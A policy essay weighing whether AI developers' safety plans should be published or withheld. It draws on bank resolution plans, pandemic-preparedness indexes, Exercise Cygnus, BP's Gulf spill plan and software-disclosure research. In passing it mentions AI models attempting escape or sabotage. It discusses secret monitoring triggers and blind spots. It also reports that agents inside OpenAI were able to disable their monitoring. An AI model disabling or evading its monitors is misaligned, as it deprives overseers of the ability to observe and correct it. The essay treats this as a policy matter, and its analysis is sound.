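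Wells Fargo is the best evidence that sanctions work. It received the same bad publicity in April 2016 as the other four banks, yet in December the regulators found that it had fixed only one of its three deficiencies. They barred it from setting up new international banking entities or buying non-bank subsidiaries, and threatened to cap the size of some of its businesses if it failed again. By April 2017 it had fixed the remaining two deficiencies.

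The threat probably helped, but Wells Fargo also had several more months to do the work. In autumn 2016 it was dealing with a scandal over accounts its staff had opened without customers' permission, which may have slowed its first attempt. The sanctions also made headlines, so even this episode doesn't fully separate the effect of punishment from that of embarrassment.

Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each had a plan publicly rejected by one regulator, but without a joint finding neither bank faced immediate sanctions. Both corrected the serious faults in time for their next plans. This suggests that criticism can work even when no penalty process has begun, though both banks knew that the regulators might agree to reject the next plan. Both banks' 2017 plans still had shortcomings, compared with two of the five plans from banks under threat of sanctions, but with so few banks that difference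 could easily be chance.

Publicity may have made the banks work faster, but the public could hardly have told them what to change, because the detail was in the confidential sections. The regulators supplied the corrections, and most of what became public was their assessment of each plan. An AI law could do the same by having a regulator read an unredacted framework and publish an assessment of it.

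It is less clear whether the banks' plans would work. The regulators who demanded the improvements also judged whether the banks had made them, and none of the eight banks has failed since, so the plans remain untested. In June 2024 the regulators still found weaknesses in how four of the banks planned to unwind their derivatives in a crisis, though only the FDIC considered Citigroup's weakness a deficiency. When Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by UBS instead of using their resolution plan for the bank, so even a plan that satisfies its reviewers may go unused in a crisis.

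### Scoring countries' readiness for a pandemic

The Global Health Security Index tests whether outsiders can judge preparedness from published documents. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first edition in October 2019, working with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on their health systems, compliance with international norms, and political and other risks.

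Researchers scored countries from public sources such as laws, official reports and government websites, so a country with an excellent secret plan could get no more credit for it than a country with no plan. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second, although a 2016 exercise had exposed serious gaps in the UK's pandemic planning.

When COVID-19 spread a few months later, the index did not seem to predict which countries would have fewer deaths. *The Global Health Security Index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020) compared countries' scores with their deaths per million up to July 1, 2020. The correlation was 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It should have been negative, because better-prepared countries should have had fewer deaths.

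The Joint External Evaluation, in which outside experts assess a country's preparedness with its government, did no better, at 0.37. The two measures agreed closely with each other (0.82). This is some evidence that researchers can learn from documents much of what experts learn in person, but the measures aren't fully independent, because many of the evaluations are public and the index's researchers could draw on them.

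One reason for the odd result is that a well-prepared country finds and records more of its deaths. Suppose a disease kills 1,000 people per million in each of two countries. One tests widely and records 900 of those deaths, while the other records 300. The better-prepared country then appears to have three times the death rate. Age matters too, because rich countries tend to score higher on the index and have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous for old people.

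*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) corrected for these problems one by one and controlled for countries' pre-pandemic income. The results below cover the first 300 days after each country's first reported case.

| Measure of COVID-19 deaths | Difference in death rate for each 10% increase in the index | Range of uncertainty |
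|---|---|---|
| Deaths that countries reported | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
| Corrected for under-reporting | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
| Corrected for under-reporting and age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no difference |

The last result is barely distinguishable from no relationship. At 100 days, the fully corrected difference was larger (16%) and more certain. Preparedness may have helped most at the start, before governments had time to improvise and copy one another.

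Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) reached similar conclusions in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, using machine learning and data on excess mortality, the number of deaths above the number normally expected. They attributed the puzzle largely to oversimplified analysis and misclassified deaths, together with older populations and earlier outbreaks in highly developed countries.

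The result also depended on when deaths were counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major EU countries and the UK. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55. Anyone who judged the index after the first wave would have drawn the wrong conclusion, at least about Europe.

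Even the later studies don't establish that good plans saved lives. High-scoring countries also tend to have more money, more hospitals and more capable governments, and adjusting for income removes only some of these differences. The index covers much more than written plans, so an apparent benefit of planning could be due to a country's laboratories instead. It also can't measure the effect of publication, because it doesn't score countries' secret plans.

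The experience is still a warning to anyone who wants to test the scores that SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute give to AI frameworks by checking whether high-scoring developers report fewer incidents. A developer with good monitoring will catch more escapes and attempted sabotage, so it may look more dangerous than a competitor that doesn't monitor. A fair comparison would have to adjust for how closely each company monitors for incidents, how capable its models are and how widely people use them.

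### Which part does the work?

These cases combine four different measures, although people often cite them as evidence for "transparency". AI laws have adopted some of these measures more fully than others.

| Measure | Best evidence | Main weakness | How far it carries over to AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to plan | Larger falls in toxic releases at factories under planning laws (Bennear) | Self-reported releases; other state policies; the effect faded | Fairly well for frequent, measurable problems, but poorly for rare disasters |
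| Public involvement in drafting | Stronger plans and more implementation in 60 local planning processes (Burby) | Towns with active citizens may have done better anyway | Uncertain, because few outsiders have the expertise or see a draft |
| Expert review with sanctions | Large banks corrected plans that regulators had rejected | Few banks; publicity and sanctions came together; no real test of the plans | Well in principle, but it needs a regulator that can reject a weak framework |
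| Publication itself | Toxic releases fell after factories had to publish them | No secret comparison group; factories published results, not plans | Weakly for frameworks, perhaps better for incident counts |

The evidence is strongest for the duty to plan. Bennear's study covered thousands of plants, had a comparison group and measured actual pollution, while most of the other studies relied on opinions or on the quality of a document. Her result also means that a planning law can work even when the full plans stay largely private.

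However, there is little reason to expect a similar improvement from AI developers. A factory manager could measure waste every week, and cutting it often saved money on materials and disposal. An AI company can track and reduce security flaws or failed monitoring alerts, but it can't count the catastrophes it has prevented, and pausing a model costs money. The leading developers also wrote frameworks before any law required them to, so a legal requirement makes the most difference at companies that wouldn't have planned without one.

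Expert review ranks second. The evidence for it is thinner, but the banks' regulators could reject a plan as inadequate even if the bank had followed it fully. SB 53 gives California no power to reject a weak framework.

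## Does secrecy tend to hide weak plans?

If an author is free to publish a plan and readers would reward a good one, a withheld plan is more likely to be weak than a published one. Often one of those conditions isn't met. Secrecy was routine in two well-known cases that seem to show authors hiding bad plans, a British pandemic exercise and BP's plan for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico. An outsider could therefore have learned little from the secrecy at the time.

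### Why good plans might come out on their own

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made an argument that implies only the worst plans should stay secret. They wrote about sellers who know how good their product is when their customers don't. A seller can't lie, because customers can check whatever it shows them, but it can withhold information.

Imagine 100 authors whose plans have quality scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each author knows their own score and wants readers to think well of them. Readers first assume that an unpublished plan has the average score of 50, so every author with a score above 50 gains by publishing. The plans still unpublished then run from 0 to 50 and average 25. Once readers realize this, authors above 25 publish too, the average falls to 12.5, and so on until only the worst plan is left. Economists call this "unravelling".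 By the end, readers can correctly infer that an unpublished plan has the lowest score.

The same reasoning applies to vague statements. If a developer says it tests its models "regularly", a sceptical reader should assume it tests them as rarely as the word allows, because a developer that tested every month would have said so. Readers should be equally suspicious of a gap in a redacted plan, unless the developer had a reason to remove a good passage.

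AI developers haven't behaved as this argument predicts. Eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments still had no published framework in December 2025. DeepSeek and Mistral have tolerated an F from the Future of Life Institute, the same grade they would get from a reader who fully accepted the argument. Either these companies have no plan worth publishing, or some step in the argument is wrong.

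### When some authors can't publish

Ronald Dye identified one such failure in 1985. Some company managers say nothing because they have nothing to report, and investors can't tell them apart from managers who are hiding bad news. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed Dye's model further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. Someone who has written a safety plan is in a similar position if a security rule prevents them from publishing it and readers can't check whether the rule really applies.

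Suppose 20 of the 100 authors can't publish, and their plans are as good on average as everyone else's. Readers again start by assuming that an unpublished plan scores 50, so the 40 free authors above 50 publish. The unpublished plans now belong to 20 barred authors, who average 50, and 40 free authors, who average 25. Together they average 33, so free authors between 33 and 50 publish as well. That lowers the average to about 31, where it settles. A free author who scores 32 gains a little by publishing, while one who scores 30 does better by not publishing, because readers can't tell which unpublished plans come from barred authors.

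At the cutoff, *t*, an author's score equals the average of all the withheld plans. If *p* is the share of authors who can't publish:

t = [50p + (1 − p)(t/100)(t/2)] ÷ [p + (1 − p)(t/100)]

The numerator is the total score of the barred authors and the free authors who stay silent, and the denominator is the number of authors in those two groups. The solution is t = 100√p ÷ (1 + √p).

| Authors who can't publish | Cutoff, and average score of withheld plans | Withheld plans whose authors could have published | Withheld plans that score above 50 |
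|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 78% | 11% |
| 20% | 31 | 55% | 22% |
| 50% | 41 | 29% | 35% |

When 20% of authors are barred from publishing, 22% of withheld plans score above 50, compared with 72% of published ones. Secrecy is therefore evidence that a plan is weak, but readers who know only that a plan is secret will often be wrong if they assume it is weak.

Authors with sound plans lose out when they can't publish. Readers treat a plan that scores 90 but is barred from publication the same as a plan that scores 5 and whose author chose to withhold it. The weak author also has every reason to claim that security prevents publication. If someone readers trusted could confirm which authors were really barred, readers would rate those authors' plans at 50, and the other authors would all end up publishing, down to the weakest.

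The figures also depend on the barred plans being of average quality. They might be better, because a specific plan contains more that an attacker could use, or worse, because fewer people have corrected them. With 20% of authors barred, the cutoff would rise from 31 to 39 if the barred plans averaged 70, and fall to 21 if they averaged 30. Nobody has data of this kind for AI plans, including the unpublished US framework for testing models, so readers can use the model to decide which way to adjust their view of an unpublished plan, but not by how much.

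An author's later behaviour can reveal that it chose to keep its plan secret. Kwon notes that managers sometimes release information after investors have learned bad news from another source, to show that matters aren't as bad as feared. This suggests that they had the information all along. Suppose an accident leads readers to lower their guess of a secret plan's score from 31 to 15. An author whose plan scores 25 now gains by publishing, and unless a real restriction has just ended, it could have published before the accident.

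### Readers who don't react

Even an author who is free to publish a plan will bother only if readers respond to it. A company whose customers choose a model for its price and abilities may gain nothing from publishing an excellent safety plan. Readers also have to know that a plan exists before they can conclude anything from a company's decision not to publish it.

Readers must also be able to recognize a good plan. If a symbolic plan impresses them as much as a sound one, an author with a weak plan may be happy to publish it, and publication no longer indicates that a plan is sound. Even specialists find plans hard to judge. The Future of Life Institute's panel raised Anthropic's grade after version 3.0, although Zhu's count of the changes suggested that the plan had become weaker.

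Publishing can also harm the author, such as through legal exposure or the loss of a trade secret. If that harm is as bad as losing 10 points, plans that score below 20 stay secret even when nobody is barred from publishing. The withheld plans then average 10, so an author with a score of 19 would gain only 9 points by publishing, which doesn't make up for the harm. Readers may cause some of the harm. For example, a developer that reveals strict and expensive safeguards shows a regulator that the industry can afford them, and the regulator might then make them compulsory.

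The argument also assumes that authors know how good their plans are and decide separately whether to publish each one. Many organizations instead withhold every document of a certain type, good or bad, because they always have.

### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, more than 950 people from British government departments, health services, local emergency forums and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a flu pandemic with 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The main finding of Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017), quoted in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, was that Britain's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

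The government did not initially publish the report. In April 2020, Moosa Qureshi, a National Health Service doctor, requested the findings under the Freedom of Information Act, but the health department repeatedly postponed its decision. The Guardian published a leaked copy in May, during the first wave of COVID-19. In late September, the Information Commissioner ordered the department to respond, and the Health Secretary published the report on October 20.

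Even then, some of the material stayed secret. In Leigh Day's *Response to announcement of publication of Cygnus Report* (2020), Qureshi and the journalist Tommy Greene complained that the official text was the one The Guardian had already published and lacked the full findings. In June 2021, the Information Commissioner ordered the department to release two briefing papers written after the exercise, one on hospital surge and triage and one on social care, according to Leigh Day's *Information Commissioner orders DHSC to disclose pandemic surge planning documents* (2021). The Commissioner's Office ruled separately on reports that local forums had submitted during the exercise and the minutes of its simulated crisis meetings, both of which the Cabinet Office had withheld.

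In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*, a minister said that the government "does not routinely publish reports on exercises", and that it was cautious in 2020 because publication might have harmed the response to the pandemic. Concern about the response can't explain why the report stayed unpublished in the two and a half years before the pandemic. The government's usual practice can, but it weakens the case that the government was hiding bad news. If officials would have left a glowing report unpublished too, an outsider in 2018 could have inferred almost nothing from their silence. Their resistance in 2020 is more suspicious, because by then people were asking for this particular report.

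Secrecy did keep findings from organizations that could have used them. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only through another organization's lawsuit in 2020. The Royal College of Nursing and private care homes couldn't learn from it either, although the exercise had shown that hospitals might need to move patients into social care. The association did not learn of Exercise Alice, an earlier exercise on dangerous infectious diseases, until autumn 2022. Its chief executive said that knowing about the possible need for quarantine, among other issues, "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning".

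It is less clear that publication would have made the government itself act. Ministers and officials had the findings and did little with them. The cabinet sub-committee that discussed the exercise in February 2017 never met again, and the board it set up to fix the problems went a year without meeting. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. The government had moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its planning for leaving the European Union without a deal, though the UK Covid-19 Inquiry thought the work would have missed its deadline anyway. The Inquiry claims only that wider publication "may have triggered comment and response from others". Still, if the findings had been published, councils and care homes could have prepared better without persuading any ministers, so publishing a bad result can help people even if its author ignores it.

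The inquiry recommends that governments publish a report within three months of each emergency exercise and an action plan within six, unless national security prevents it.

### A bad plan that anyone could read

The Cygnus report described a test of Britain's plans. The main plan, the UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy, had been public since November 2011. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found four major flaws in it: it paid too little attention to prevention, dealt only with influenza, did not properly consider what response would be proportionate, and lacked an effective economic and social strategy.

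Readers could see the problem with prevention without any secret information. The strategy assumed that a new virus would almost certainly spread and that local measures could do little to slow it. In its worst case, half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of them would die, which the inquiry calculates as up to 837,500 deaths based on Britain's 2020 population. The strategy aimed to "cope with" as many as 315,000 additional deaths in 15 weeks. It didn't discuss suppressing an outbreak, and it stopped far short of planning for a lockdown.

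The government left the strategy unchanged for more than eight years. Officials recorded in 2018 and 2019 that it needed a "refresh", meaning minor updates. When COVID-19 arrived, the government abandoned the strategy instead of adapting it, and Matt Hancock, then Health Secretary, later called it "woefully inadequate". The inquiry says that its flaws were "there for everyone to see".

Some of these flaws look more obvious in hindsight than they were. George Osborne, a former finance minister, told the inquiry that he knew of no western treasury that had planned for people staying at home for months. Planning only for flu was easier to fault in advance, because the strategy itself mentioned SARS, a different disease that had spread internationally in 2003. Yet Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer from 2010 to 2019, couldn't recall a debate about including other kinds of pandemic.

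The case shows that publishing a plan gives little protection if no reader has both the skill to judge it and the power to change it. The inquiry found no formal system for making ministers or experts reconsider the strategy from first principles. An outsider who relied on the unravelling argument would have trusted the published strategy more than the secret exercise report, although the report was far closer to the truth.

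### BP's spill plan

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and started a spill of more than four million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. BP, which was drilling the well, had a 582-page regional response plan. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal agency that then regulated offshore drilling, had approved it the year before.

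BP's oil spill response plan for the Gulf listed walruses and sea otters among the local wildlife and gave a Japanese home shopping site as the address of an equipment supplier, according to *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, a press release from the environmental watchdog PEER. PEER suspected that BP had copied parts of the plan from one for the Arctic. More seriously, the plan never explained how to stop a deepwater blowout, the kind of accident that had just happened. An Associated Press analysis, published in the Christian Science Monitor as *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus*, also found wrong names and numbers for wildlife specialists and disconnected phone lines.

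Very few people could have noticed this beforehand. The National Oil Spill Commission, which President Obama appointed to investigate the disaster, found that MMS generally didn't send companies' spill plans to other federal agencies for review. MMS's own environmental office saw only a few. The public had no chance to comment on the plans and couldn't read them after approval.

The journalist Karen Dalton Beninato obtained BP's plan and posted it online in early June 2010. Two days later, Denison (2010), in *Another BP leak*, noted that MMS also had a copy on its website, though he didn't know how long it had been there. Given what the commission found, the agency probably posted it after the spill began.

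Outsiders found serious problems almost at once. Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, saw that the plan's worst case for sites more than ten miles offshore was a total leak of 177,400 barrels, when government estimates of the actual spill were already at least 548,000 barrels. He also compared the plan's toxicity figures for two chemicals used to break up oil with the Environmental Protection Agency's. In one test on fish, BP's figure made the chemical look about ten times less toxic than the agency's did. He acknowledged that the difference might have an innocent explanation, because the agency tests such chemicals mixed with oil.

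This is good evidence that publication would have exposed the plan's faults, and some evidence that BP would have corrected the embarrassing ones. BP might have resisted preparing for a deepwater blowout because, unlike deleting the walruses, it would have been expensive. Readers also couldn't have found every fault from the text alone. The National Oil Spill Commission says that the response capacity described in industry plans "did not exist", which an outsider could have established only by inspecting the equipment. The commission recommended that several expert agencies review the plans, that the public have a chance to comment, and that the government publish each plan after approving it.

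It is weaker evidence that BP kept the plan secret because the plan was bad. No company had to publish its plan, so it was normal for BP not to. BP even drew attention to the plan. In Associated Press' *Rule change helped BP on Gulf project* (2010), published two weeks after the explosion, a BP spokesman insisted that it had "sufficient detail in it to deal with a blowout". BP would hardly have pointed reporters towards the plan if it had known how bad the plan was. It may not have known, in which case it couldn't have made the calculation that unravelling requires.

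### The plans nobody hears about

People learned about BP's plan because its well blew out. ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell had submitted nearly identical plans, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, a policy research group. A news report excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists says that one small Texas subcontractor wrote all five. Four of the plans mentioned walruses, and three gave the phone number of a marine scientist who had died in 2005. Without BP's accident, outsiders might never have learned of the other companies' plans.

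Secret plans usually come to light after something has gone wrong, so the known cases are a biased sample. Suppose there are 200 secret plans, half of them weak, and emergencies test 20 weak plans and 20 sound ones. Failed responses lead to inquiries, leaks and lawsuits, so the public sees 18 of the 20 weak plans. When a response goes well, hardly anyone asks for the paperwork, so the public sees only two of the sound plans. Nine-tenths of the secret plans the public knows about would then be weak, although only half of all secret plans are.

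The same process hides weak plans whose authors were lucky. In the example, outsiders never learn about 82 of the 100 weak plans. Outsiders who judge by the known cases will therefore overestimate the share of secret plans that are weak, but underestimate the number of weak ones.

Clear examples of a withheld plan that proved sound in an emergency are hard to find, as this bias would lead us to expect. Operation Yellowhammer, much of it confidential at the time, may be one. Oliver Dowden, a minister who had worked on it, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that it had made Britain "match fit" for COVID-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy. The inquiry also heard that the operation had increased stocks of critical medicines and improved officials' knowledge of supply chains. But Dowden was partly judging his own work, the operation had also taken staff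 from pandemic planning, and Britain never left the European Union in the way the plan was designed for.

The big American banks' living wills are a better example. Regulators read the confidential sections whether or not a bank is in trouble, so neither the bank's choice nor a disaster determines which plans they see. In 2017, regulators found no faults in four of the eight plans, though they judged the plans only as written.

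The banks show that a plan with secret parts can satisfy an expert reader, but not whether secret plans are worse than public ones, because no bank published the same level of detail. To find that out for AI, an expert would have to read a random sample of published and unpublished plans without knowing which were which.

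## When do security grounds justify withholding a plan?

Security justifies withholding a passage if an attacker could do more damage with it than outside readers could prevent by correcting it. Few passages in an AI developer's plan meet that test. The clearest cases are confidential test questions, the settings of monitoring systems, and details of how the company protects its model weights. An attacker gains very little from knowing who is in charge or when the company will pause.

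### Kerckhoffs's principle

The classic argument for openness comes from military codes. In *La Cryptographie Militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a system for secure communication must not depend on secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later shortened this to "The enemy knows the system being used."

Kerckhoffs's principle allows some things to stay secret. A cipher has a method and a key, and an army can let the enemy learn the method as long as the key stays secret. The army can replace a stolen key in minutes, but replacing the method means re-equipping and retraining everyone who uses it. Similarly, computer users keep their passwords secret while the design of the software is widely known.

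Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, concede that hiding the design of a well-built system can make it harder to attack. They object to relying on secrecy, because designers who do so may feel safer than they are, and an attacker may still find a hidden flaw.

The history of "anonymized" data shows both the benefit and the risk of openness. Organizations once published personal records, including Netflix viewing histories, believing that nobody could identify the people in them. Some experts had doubts, but practice changed only after researchers publicly identified people from the data. Openness about the weakness made later practice safer, but nobody could take back the records that were already public.

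Hall and colleagues also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who says open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly. Outsiders do study AI frameworks, but companies can be slow to fix the problems they find. OpenAI's ambiguous clause on safeguards, for example, was still in force five months after critics complained about it.

### When hiding works

Soldiers warn that "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) tried to work out when secrecy improves security and when disclosure does. He asks how much disclosure would help attackers by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it would help defenders by showing them how to fix it or alerting more of them to it. Each effect can be large or small, which gives four cases.

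| | Disclosure helps attackers little | Disclosure helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps defenders a lot** | Open source: publish | Information sharing: tell defenders, but limit who else finds out |
| **Disclosure helps defenders little** | Public domain: publication does little harm | Military: keep it secret |

How much attackers gain depends largely on whether they can try again. Swire's early draft *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) gives the example of a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The first trespasser may fall in, but a survivor will walk around it next time and can tell others where it is. The owner can recover some of the advantage by digging several pits and moving them between attacks. A hidden camera stays useful longer, because an intruder can walk past it many times without learning it exists.

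Keeping a design secret soon stops protecting most software, because hackers can probe a program such as a firewall repeatedly with almost no effort and share what they learn. Software defenders also have more to gain from disclosure than an army does. An army can order all its units to fix a weakness without telling anyone else, but the maker of a popular program often cannot warn its users without also warning attackers.

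Secrecy protects some of an AI developer's defences better than others. Anyone can test the safeguards on a public chatbot thousands of times, so hiding how they work won't protect them for long. Secrecy is more useful for defences against theft, as it is for a military base, because a thief needs to succeed only once to copy the weights, and the company can tell its own staff privately about any change.

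Swire's model only involves ranking these effects as high or low, but even that can be difficult. According to a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, estimating how much an attacker learns from each attempt is harder than Swire allows. A developer may believe nobody has worked out what its filters miss, even though users have been discussing it for months.

### What happened when people disclosed software flaws

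Software offers the best data because researchers can date both the disclosure of a flaw and its fix. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) studied how disclosure affects software vendors in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. In an earlier version of this work, they used records from the security coordination centre CERT/CC and the database SecurityFocus and found that early disclosure led vendors to release fixes sooner. Vendors were faster still when CERT/CC had disclosed the flaw, so who discloses a flaw may also matter.

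In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) counted attacks on 328 randomly chosen security flaws during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. Some flaws were still secret, some were public but had no fix, and the rest were public and had one. The attacks were recorded on 14 "honeypots", decoy computers with no legitimate users, so any attempt to exploit a flaw on them was an attack.

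In theory, publishing a flaw could increase or reduce attacks. It tells more attackers about the flaw and makes the tools to exploit it cheaper, but it also prompts users to protect themselves, which leaves fewer easy targets. In the data, attacks on initially secret flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell rapidly. Attackers had evidently found some of these flaws before they were published, as Kerckhoffs would have expected.

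That result depends on few cases, since only 38 of the flaws were secret at the start and five at the end. People may also be more likely to report a flaw when they see someone exploiting it, in which case attacks might have peaked around that time anyway.

When a company fixed a flaw that nobody had published, attacks on it jumped and then gradually declined, probably because attackers could learn about the flaw from the fix before all users had installed it. Publishing a safety plan with its changes marked could reveal weaknesses in the same way. If a developer rewrites its rule on monitoring overnight training runs, for example, a reader may guess that nobody was watching them before.

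*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares security flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and spread to more targets, but it did not change the total number of attacks. The effect was larger when many flaws were disclosed at once and defenders were busy. Security researchers now usually tell the company first and publish after a delay, which gives the company time to fix the flaw. An earlier theoretical model by Arora and two colleagues supports this compromise. In the model, neither secrecy nor instant disclosure was best, and a deadline could push companies to fix flaws in time.

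These studies are only a rough guide to safety plans. A company can fix a program with a few lines of code, but fixing a weak pause clause may require its executives to accept a delay. The honeypots also couldn't record attacks aimed at a particular organization, which is how a foreign government would probably try to steal model weights.

### What attackers can already find

An attacker gains nothing from a document that only repeats what is easily available elsewhere. After September 11, 2001, US agencies removed maps and other geographic data from public view, and two federal mapping agencies asked the research organization RAND how much of this kind of data would help a terrorist. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004) surveyed 465 federal sources and identified the 629 datasets most likely to cover important sites.

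At most 37 of these datasets (fewer than 6%) looked useful to an attacker. At most six (fewer than 1%) were both useful and hard to replace from other sources, and agencies had already withdrawn those. None was essential to an attack. Baker and colleagues recommend that officials consider whether a dataset is useful to an attacker, whether the attacker could get the same information elsewhere, and whether the security gained by restricting it outweighs the loss to its other users.

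The percentages are analysts' judgements, because RAND couldn't observe what terrorists used. They also don't mean that 99% of an AI plan would be harmless. Baker and colleagues found that attackers can easily choose and locate a target from public information, but struggle to learn its internal layout, weak points and current security practices. A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights would give attackers the kind of information they struggle to find.

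A US nuclear emergency plan shows what happens when officials ignore whether a document is available elsewhere. In 1997, the author L. Douglas Keeney obtained the Defense Department's 1958 "Emergency Plans Book," which described how the country would respond to a nuclear attack, from the National Archives. He published it in 2002 as *The Doomsday Scenario*. When he returned to the archives in 2005, everything he had retrieved was gone. According to Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, officials had withdrawn the documents in 1997, but anyone could still buy the book on Amazon.

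The withdrawal may have made some sense in 1997, before Keeney's book came out. After the book was published in 2002, an enemy could get the plan by buying a copy, while historians still couldn't read it at the archives.

### The chemical accident scenarios

Sometimes the same passage is useful to both attackers and defenders. Under the Clean Air Act, American facilities that handle large amounts of extremely hazardous chemicals must file a risk management plan. Part of the plan estimates how an accidental release would affect the area outside the facility. Neighbours can use this estimate to decide how to protect themselves, but a terrorist could use it to choose a target.

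The *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) restricted public access to the worst-case scenarios for a year while the government studied the danger of releasing them. EHS Today's *RMP Law Reduces Most Propane Rules* reports that Congress feared terrorists would misuse them if the scenarios appeared on the internet. The Department of Justice (2000) published an assessment of the risk that April, and the government issued permanent rules on access in August.

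Congress restricted only the dangerous section of the plans. To make up for the lost access, it required many facilities to hold public meetings about the restricted information by February 1, 2000, according to an alert from AMSA, an association of sewage agencies. At a meeting, neighbours can learn about one plant without anybody getting a searchable list of the plants whose failure would harm the most people. It is hard to know whether the restriction prevented any attacks, but Congress did at least give the people who needed the information another way to get it.

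### A break-even example

A simple calculation shows which facts the decision depends on. All the numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose a secret plan fails in 30% of emergencies. If its author publishes it, outside readers get 40% of those failures fixed, which lowers the failure rate by 12 percentage points. But in a quarter of emergencies, an adversary has read the plan, which makes failure 20 points more likely in those cases and adds 5 points to the overall rate. Publishing is therefore better in this example, because it lowers the overall failure rate from 30% to 23%.

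If readers get only 10% of the failures fixed, the gain is 3 points, the loss is still 5, and withholding wins. In general, publication reduces failures if

failure rate × share of failures fixed > share of emergencies with an informed adversary × added risk of failure

| Share of failures fixed | Gain | Loss | Failure rate if published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12 points | 5 points | 23% |
| 17% (break-even) | 5 points | 5 points | 30% |
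| 10% | 3 points | 5 points | 32% |

The calculation counts all failures equally, but a failure during an attack might do more harm than one during an accident. In the first case, publication cuts failures by 12 points where there is no informed adversary and raises them by 8 where there is one. Accidents are three times as common as attacks, so publication is still better unless a failure during an attack does more than four and a half times as much harm as one during an accident.

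A developer partly controls what share of failures get fixed. If it ignores its critics, publication becomes less useful, which strengthens its security argument for keeping the plan secret. A regulator shouldn't reward this. It could instead ask how many failures the developer would fix if it took criticism seriously, and require the developer to respond to its critics.

This calculation also leaves out people who could use a plan to prepare. British councils could have acted on the Exercise Cygnus findings even if ministers ignored them, and a hospital or power company might use an AI developer's emergency plan in the same way.

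### Applying the test clause by clause

Many clauses in a safety plan contain both a promise, which outsiders can judge, and an operating detail, which an attacker can use. An author can publish the promise and withhold the detail, much as a cipher's method can be public while its key stays secret.

| Part of an AI plan | What it could give an adversary | What to publish | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
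| Roles | Someone to impersonate, bribe or threaten | Which office decides, and who takes over if nobody answers | Personal names and phone numbers |
| Capability thresholds | Very little | The full definition | Normally nothing |
| Pause conditions | At most, a way to provoke a false alarm | The trigger, the deadline and who can lift the pause | Normally nothing |
| Biological test details | Hints about which obstacles matter most and what help would overcome them | The type of test, who took it, the pass mark and the result | The tasks and the model's answers |
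| Security of model weights | A guide to which defences to avoid | The standard the company meets and who checked it | Layout, equipment and known weaknesses |
| Monitoring settings | Knowledge of what goes unnoticed | What the company monitors, how quickly staff respond and how often tests get past them | Exact triggers and blind spots |
| Confidential test questions | A chance to prepare the answers | How the questions were written and scored, with a few retired examples | Questions still in use |

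Thresholds and pause conditions should nearly always be public. Knowing that a developer will stop training at a certain level of capability doesn't help an attacker steal its model. Publishing these clauses also lets outside readers catch vagueness in them, which is the fault they are best able to catch.

Information about the security of model weights is harder to split into public and confidential parts. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, suggests that companies tell the public whether their security is good enough to meet their commitments, and give governments the details and the security level they have reached. This keeps the details confidential, but outsiders can't check a bare statement that security is adequate. Companies could make the statement more useful, without helping a thief, by naming an independent assessor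 and giving the date of the last inspection.

Belfield also considers whether a company should reveal which data centre it will use for training. Publishing this might make a cyberattack easier, but the largest sites are becoming obvious and their power supply is often visible by satellite, so secrecy about them protects very little.

Monitoring settings resemble Swire's hidden camera, so keeping them secret stays useful for longer. But when OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring, outsiders learned that the safeguard had failed without needing to know which commands the agents had used.

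Some of these secrets should also have an end date. A test question is no longer sensitive once the developer stops using it, and a weakness in a data centre matters much less once it is fixed. A developer could wait a fixed period and then publish what it withheld, as is the practice for software flaws, and ask for an extension if the danger remained.

### Trade secrets and embarrassment

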